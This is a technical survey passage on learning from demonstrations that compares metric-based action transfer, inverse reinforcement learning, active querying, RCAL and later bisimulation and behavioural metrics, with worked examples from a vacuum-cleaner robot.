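In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Melo and Lopes mention that their 2010 work combined a metric with active learning, in which the learner chooses which states to query. The same group's best-documented rule for this choice, published for IRL by Lopes, Melo and Montesano in 2009, selects the state where the learner's estimate of the correct action is most uncertain.

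Lopes sets out the rule in a few steps. The learner draws a sample of rewards that are probable given the demonstration. Each reward leads to a policy, and each policy gives every action in every state some probability. For a state $x$ and an action $a$, let $\mu_{xa}$ be the distribution of that probability across the sample. Its entropy $H(\mu_{xa})$ is zero if all the sampled policies agree, and grows as they disagree. The learner averages the entropy over the actions,

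$$H(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a H(\mu_{xa}),$$

asks the expert about the state with the largest $H(x)$, adds the answer to $D$, and starts again.

In the vacuum cleaner example, suppose the expert has rolled from the bedroom into the hall. A reward for docking and a reward for waiting in the hall explain this equally well. Both rewards give the same optimal policy in the bedroom, so $H$ is zero there. In the hall, docking has probability 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and waiting has the reverse, so each action has an entropy of one bit. Rolling back to the bedroom has probability 0 under both rewards, so its entropy is zero. Averaged over the three actions, $H$ is two thirds of a bit in the hall. The learner therefore asks about the hall, and the answer shows which reward is correct.

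With optimal policies, the rule also ignores differences between rewards that don't matter for behaviour, such as whether docking earns 10 or 20.

Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso had also proposed a robot that asks for help, in a system called confidence-based autonomy (2009). That robot considers only the situations it meets while working, and asks whenever it isn't confident. In their 2013 paper, Melo and Lopes call this strategy "mellow", because it accepts any question that is at all informative; the 2009 rule, by contrast, is "aggressive", because it searches the whole state space for a highly informative question.

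An aggressive learner may need fewer answers, but someone may have to carry the robot to the chosen state or describe the state to the expert. Lopes also presents a version that treats $H(x)$ as a reward, plans a route through the uncertain states, and asks for a demonstration along the whole route. He concludes that active questions can reduce the number of demonstrations, but how much they help depends on what the learner already assumes about the form of the reward.

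A kernel classifier can follow a similar strategy without sampling any rewards. However, vote shares alone are not enough to measure its confidence. If the expert has demonstrated only $s_2$, Right gets 100% of the vote in $s_1$, even though the similarity between the two states is only 0.022. One remedy is to start each action with a small number of votes, say 0.1. The share for Right in $s_1$ then drops to 55%, which correctly reflects that the learner has almost no evidence about that state. If it queries $s_1$ and the expert answers Left, Left gets 90% in both $s_1$ and $s_3$, because they are at distance zero, so one query settles both states.

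Fast updates are especially useful here, because the expert may be waiting for the next question. After each answer, a learner that uses the weighted vote adds one term to the vote in each state, whereas an IRL learner has to revise its beliefs about the reward and recompute the policies.

### Between cloning and inferring a reward

The metric method uses much of the same knowledge as IRL, but it has the same kind of output as behavioural cloning.

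| | Behavioural cloning | Metric method | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs besides demonstrations | A useful description of the states | The MDP's structure and a suitable state metric | The transition probabilities and assumptions about possible rewards |
| Infers | Which actions go with which descriptions | Which actions go with which groups of similar states | A reward that explains the actions |
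| Produces | A policy | A policy | A reward, then a policy through planning |

A person can also tell the learner which states are alike. *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies* (2012) describes a method that takes this knowledge as a weighted graph or a kernel matrix, which loosely indicates which states should have similar optimal actions. The method assigns a low probability to policies that disagree with the graph. In the corridor, a person would connect L2 with L3 and avoid the error that the bisimulation metric causes. But that person has to know enough about the task to draw the graph, whereas Melo and Lopes obtain the similarities from the MDP.

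Like behavioural cloning, the metric method keeps no record of what the expert's actions were for, and this matters most when the environment changes.

Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner blocks the door between the bedroom and the hall and opens another route to the dock through the study. A learner that has inferred a reward for docking can plan the new route without more demonstrations. A metric learner can recompute its distances, but the demonstrated action in the bedroom is still to roll into the hall. The new distances may also spread this outdated action to other rooms that now resemble the bedroom. The expert therefore has to provide new demonstrations.

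IRL has this advantage only if the inferred reward is close enough to the true one. If the learner had inferred that the task was to wait in the hall, it would ignore the dock in the new layout too.

A metric that compares states across two MDPs could identify the old demonstrations that still apply. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops such a metric and derives tighter bounds for policy transfer than those from the standard bisimulation metric. A learner could use it to keep demonstrated actions only where the old and new states match closely. In the remaining states, the learner would still need an expert or a reward to plan with.

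## The need for a full model, and later ways round it

Computing a bisimulation metric requires the transition probabilities of the whole MDP. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) objected to Melo and Lopes's method because this requirement can be too demanding in real applications. For example, a robot's owner may have logs of what the robot did but rarely knows the transition probabilities.

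Most IRL methods of the time had the same weakness, because they had to solve MDPs. Piot and colleagues wanted a classifier that used the structure of the MDP but could learn that structure from logs.

### A classifier whose scores imply a reward

Their algorithm, RCAL (Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning), uses $m$ sampled transitions $(x_j, a_j, x'_j)$ in addition to the $n$ demonstrated pairs in $D$. Each transition records a state, an action and the state that followed. The transitions can come from a robot moving at random, or from the expert's own steps if no others are available.

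The learner gives every state-action pair a score $q(x,a)$ and takes the action with the highest score. A large-margin classifier chooses the scores that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_a\big(q(x_i,a)+\ell_i(a)\big)-q(x_i,a_i)\Big],$$

where $\ell_i(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action $a_i$ and 1 for any other. A demonstrated state adds nothing to this loss once the expert's action outscores every rival by at least 1. Up to this point the method is behavioural cloning.

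RCAL then treats the scores as optimal action values. Rearranging the equation for $Q^*$ shows which reward would produce them:

$$r_q(x,a) = q(x,a) - \gamma\sum_y P_a(x,y)\max_b q(y,b).$$

The learner doesn't know $P$, but each sampled transition gives an estimate of this reward. RCAL adds the average size of the estimates to the classifier's loss, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big|\,q(x_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_b q(x'_j,b)\Big|.$$

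This penalty reflects an assumption that the true reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Where the reward is zero, an action's score must equal the discounted best score in the state it leads to. The demonstrated actions therefore influence the scores of other states along the sampled transitions, and the learner needs neither a distance between states nor a solved MDP.

Piot and colleagues use boosting to minimize the total. They start with all scores at zero, fit a small decision tree to the change that would reduce the total fastest, add it to the scores, and repeat. Useful features are learned as the trees are fitted, so nobody has to design the features. But the total is not a convex function of the scores, so the procedure may miss the best solution.

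The penalty depends on the size of the implied rewards, not strictly on their number. In the vacuum cleaner example, a reward of 10 for docking and a reward of 1 for each step of waiting in the hall explain the expert's move out of the bedroom equally well, and give the classifier the same loss. With one sample of each of the five possible moves, the implied rewards add up to 10 for docking and 1 for waiting, so RCAL favours the waiting explanation.

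Random transitions also raise the penalty. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A score of 4.5 for that action implies a reward of zero, but each sample gives an estimate of 4.5 or −4.5, so the average absolute value is 4.5. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is stricter than one on the true implied reward.

### Driving and random MDPs

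Piot and colleagues tested RCAL on a simulated three-lane highway with five actions and a reward that favours speed and punishes collisions and leaving the road. For each length of drive, they averaged results over 100 data sets of five expert drives each. They compared RCAL, using 30 trees and $\beta = 0.1$, against two IRL algorithms and the same classifier without the penalty.

One of these was SCIRL, which Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012). It estimates which features the expert will encounter after each action, trains a classifier on those estimates, and uses the classifier's weights as the reward. Neither IRL algorithm has to solve an MDP to find its reward, but turning the reward into a policy still takes planning. Piot and colleagues did this with LSPI, which plans from sampled transitions.

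With only the expert's drives, LSPI did not converge, and RCAL did better than the plain classifier. The researchers then added 100 random drives of ten steps each. SCIRL now performed about as well as RCAL, though RCAL reached its best performance with shorter demonstrations. The plain classifier did much worse than RCAL. SCIRL used 3,645 hand-designed features.

The second test used Garnets, which are randomly generated MDPs. Piot and colleagues generated 100 of them, with up to 100,000 states, and placed a reward of 1 in a tenth of the states. RCAL outperformed the plain classifier slightly when given only expert data, and by a wide margin when also given 100 random ten-step trajectories. The IRL algorithms did poorly, but Piot and colleagues attribute this to LSPI failing on the larger problems or to unsuitable features, so the test is weak evidence of how good the inferred rewards were.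 The results show that sampled transitions can improve a classifier, but because Piot and colleagues did not run Melo and Lopes's method, they don't show whether RCAL generalizes better than a metric would on a problem small enough for both.

A year earlier, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, had made a cleaner comparison between classification and IRL. They used 100 Garnets with 50 to 100 states and gave the IRL algorithms the full dynamics for planning, so LSPI played no part. Each learner saw one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. The results depended on the hidden reward:

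- When every state-action pair had its own random reward, classification did better than IRL as the data increased.
- When at most one pair in fifty had a reward, IRL improved and classification got somewhat worse.
- When the reward depended only on the state, IRL did better than classification.

Piot and colleagues suggest that a wrong action does little harm if rewards are everywhere, because similar rewards will come up in the next states. When rewards are rare, one mistake can take the learner off the path to them.

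Their theoretical result, by contrast, suggested that estimating a reward only adds errors. If rewards are at most 1 in size and the classifier disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states drawn from the expert's long-run distribution, the average loss in value is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This compared favourably with the known bound for SCIRL. However, the experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, for which the bound is 200 at an error rate of 1%. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound does not show which method will do better over long horizons.

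They also changed the transition probabilities after learning, while keeping the same possible next states. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the IRL learners did better than even a perfect copy of the expert's old policy. RCAL, like cloning and the metric method, lacks this advantage of an inferred reward in a changed environment.

### Similar states without a bisimulation metric

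In May 2010, a few months before the metric paper appeared, Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010) also proposed a way to carry demonstrated actions over to similar states. *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* describes how to extend the expert's policy to unvisited regions. Like the lax metric, a homomorphism matches actions as well as states. In a soft homomorphism, a state can match several others to different degrees.

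The learner can use the extended policy directly or use it to improve IRL. Many IRL algorithms use the frequency with which the expert encounters each feature, and a few trajectories give a poor estimate of it when outcomes are random. With the extended policy, the learner can calculate these frequencies rather than estimate them from the trajectories. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2013) developed this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* and reported that it learned good policies from few examples in simulated robot navigation. But they assumed known dynamics, so the objection to the metric applies to their method too.

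In the Markov-field method of 2012, a person supplies the graph of similar states. *Structured Apprenticeship Learning*, by Boularias et al., first presented the method as a remedy for noisy reward features. If a sensor misreads one state, neighbouring states can correct the error. The full version, in *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies*, scores a whole policy by its value under a learned reward plus a bonus for choosing similar actions in neighbouring states. If the person's graph is misleading, fitting the demonstration should drive the weight of the bonus towards zero, which leaves ordinary IRL. A kernel vote has no such safeguard, because it relies on its distances however poorly they fit the demonstrations.

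The drawback is that exact learning takes a lot of computation. It requires a sum over all possible policies, and an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, of them. The researchers used shortcuts, and taught a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by the handle from six trajectories with a single object. On new objects, their method grasped successfully more often than either IRL without the graph or a graph-based classifier that ignored later rewards.

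Melo and Lopes returned to explicit rewards in 2013 with GBS-IRL, an active method based on generalized binary search. The learner starts with a finite list of $N$ candidate hypotheses about the task. It asks the expert about a state where the probable candidates disagree, then lowers the weight of those that contradict the answer. Melo and Lopes proved that, under their assumptions, the probability of still favouring a wrong candidate after $t$ answers is at most $N(1-c)^t$, where $c$ depends on the problem and on how reliable the expert is. If $c$ is 0.1, reducing this probability to 5% takes at most 94 questions for a thousand candidates and 160 for a million. The 2010 abstract contains no such guarantee. Like other IRL methods that plan, GBS-IRL still needs a model.

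### Cheaper metrics, estimated from samples

Research on the metrics themselves went on mostly outside learning from demonstration. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro reduced their cost by comparing states under one fixed policy $\pi$, instead of under every action:

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(s,\cdot),P^\pi(t,\cdot)\big),$$

where $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the expected reward and the transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, this reduces the transport problems per sweep from 19,800 to 4,950. If every move has one certain outcome, there is no transport problem to solve, and a learner can update the metric from pairs of observed transitions, without a model.

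Castro and colleagues extended this to random outcomes in 2021 with a distance called MICo. It replaces the optimal transport distance with the average distance between two independently drawn next states, so two sampled transitions again give an estimate. As a result, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. For example, if a state leads with equal probability to two states that are at distance 1 from each other and 0 from themselves, its distance from itself is $0.5\gamma$.

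These metrics are easier to compute, but they don't justify copying actions between states. In the three-state example, Left is best in $s_1$ and Right is best in $s_2$. Under the optimal policy the agent earns 1 in either state and moves to the goal, so $d^\pi(s_1,s_2) = 0$. A classifier using this distance would therefore copy Left into $s_2$.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

The policy similarity metric avoids this problem. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the optimal policy's actions:

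$$d(s,t) = \mathrm{dist}\big(\pi^*(s),\pi^*(t)\big) + \gamma\, W_d\big(P^{\pi^*}(s,\cdot),P^{\pi^*}(t,\cdot)\big).$$

Two states are close if the optimal actions are similar in both and in the states that follow. This definition also corrects the mistake in the corridor example, where the bisimulation metric put L2 closer to R2 than to L3. Suppose different actions are at distance 1 and the robot stays still once it has docked. The optimal actions from L2 and L3 agree for two steps and differ on the third, when the robot that started in L2 has already docked, so the distance is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The optimal actions from L2 and R2 differ on the first two steps, so the distance is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. L3 is now closer to L2 than R2 is, and its action is the right one to copy.

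The formula contains no reward, which removes another difficulty of the 2010 approach. But computing the metric requires the optimal action in both states, and in an undemonstrated state that is what the learner is trying to find. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this circularity by computing the metric on training tasks with known good policies. They then train a neural network to give similar internal representations to states that are close under the metric, and use the network on new tasks. One test was a simple game in which the agent has to jump over an obstacle whose position varies. The approach suits a learner with complete demonstrations of several related tasks better than one with six labelled states in a single task.

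### From a distance to a valid kernel

Turning distances into similarities creates another difficulty for the learner. Support-vector machines assume that the kernel is positive semidefinite, which means that the sum $\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j k(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative for any states $x_i$ and any weights $w_i$. Without this property, the usual training problem may no longer be convex. The formula $e^{-d/\sigma}$ doesn't guarantee the property for an arbitrary distance $d$, and the resulting kernel can lack it when $d$ is a bisimulation metric.

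One example has five states, two in group A and three in group B, and one action named after each state. Each action has a reward of 0 in its own state, 1 in the other states of the same group and 0.5 in the other group, and always leads to the same absorbing goal. With $c_R = 0.1$, states in the same group are 0.1 apart and states in different groups are 0.05 apart. The kernel is valid at $\sigma = 0.05$. At $\sigma = 0.2$ it is not, because a weight of 3 on each state in A and −2 on each state in B makes the sum about −0.6. The simple weighted vote still works, since it only adds up similarities, but a support-vector machine loses its guarantees.

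In *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Castro and colleagues build the kernel first and derive the distance from it. A simplified version, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

$$k(x,y) = 1-|r^\pi(x)-r^\pi(y)| + \gamma\sum_{x',y'}P^\pi(x,x')\,P^\pi(y,y')\,k(x',y').$$

The reward term is a valid kernel, averaging a valid kernel over independent next states gives another, and the sum of valid kernels is valid, so repeated sweeps from $k = 0$ always produce valid kernels. The squared distance, $k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$, is zero between any state and itself, which repairs the defect in MICo. However, because this kernel compares rewards under one policy, it still can't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$. Replacing the reward term with 1 when the policy's actions agree and 0 when they differ would separate them, and the same argument shows that the resulting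 kernel is valid.

### State metrics in 2025

Recent theory makes it possible to estimate how much data would replace a full model. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* gives an explicit number of samples for estimating its metric between states of different MDPs. With differences in reward of at most 1, each action in each state needs

$$K \ge \ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{\gamma^2|X|^2}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

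samples for an error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\alpha$. For 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and an error of 1 on a scale where distances reach 10, that is about 150 million. The derivation also applies its probability bound to one transition at a time, and covering all of them at once would raise the figure about fourfold. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. But it gives no assurance that a learner could estimate the metric from a modest log.

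The same work bounds the loss when each state in a new MDP is assigned the action that an optimal policy takes in the closest state of the old MDP. The bound has the same form as the earlier guarantee for copying actions at every step. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, the new bound held in all 100 trials at each of nine discount factors, while an older empirical measure sometimes fell below the actual loss.

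Work on exact structure also continues. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) study when a policy optimal in a smaller, merged MDP remains optimal in the original. They base equivalence on a linear relationship between value functions.

In large problems, neural networks now learn approximate metrics from data, usually alongside several other training objectives. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five metric-based methods with two that use no metric, to find out how much the metric itself contributes. They used 370 configurations of simulated robot control tasks with irrelevant noise or distracting backgrounds. The two methods without a metric were SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds to SAC the task of predicting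 the next reward and the network's own next internal representation.

Two metric-based methods did best, SimSR on most tasks where the learner received numerical measurements and RAP on most tasks with images. But SimSR also predicts its next representation and normalizes its representations to a fixed length. When Luo and colleagues added a common form of normalization to the other methods, DeepMDP largely caught up. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 on four of the tasks.

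| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with normalization | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 |

They then trained a separate network on the metric objective alone. To measure how well it filtered out noise, they compared the average distance between representations of the same underlying state under different noise with the average distance between representations of randomly chosen states. The metric objective removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did, and adding it to self-prediction generally didn't improve the result further.

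This may be partly because the learned metrics differ from the one in the theory. An exact bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to two states that differ only in irrelevant noise. All five methods instead approximate policy-based or MICo-type distances, and Luo and colleagues show that a policy-based metric can still depend on noise even when the policy is optimal. For instance, if two actions are equally good and the policy chooses between them by the colour of the wall, the colour can affect the distance.

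These experiments concern agents that learn from rewards through long practice, not from a few demonstrated actions. A learner with six labels has much less data for working out which states are alike, so a good metric could help it more. In 2021 Robert Dadashi and colleagues came closer to that setting with *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*. They learned a distance related to bisimulation from logged transitions and used it to keep an agent near the state-action pairs in the log. Their agent still needed logged rewards, which the demonstrations Melo and Lopes considered do not contain.
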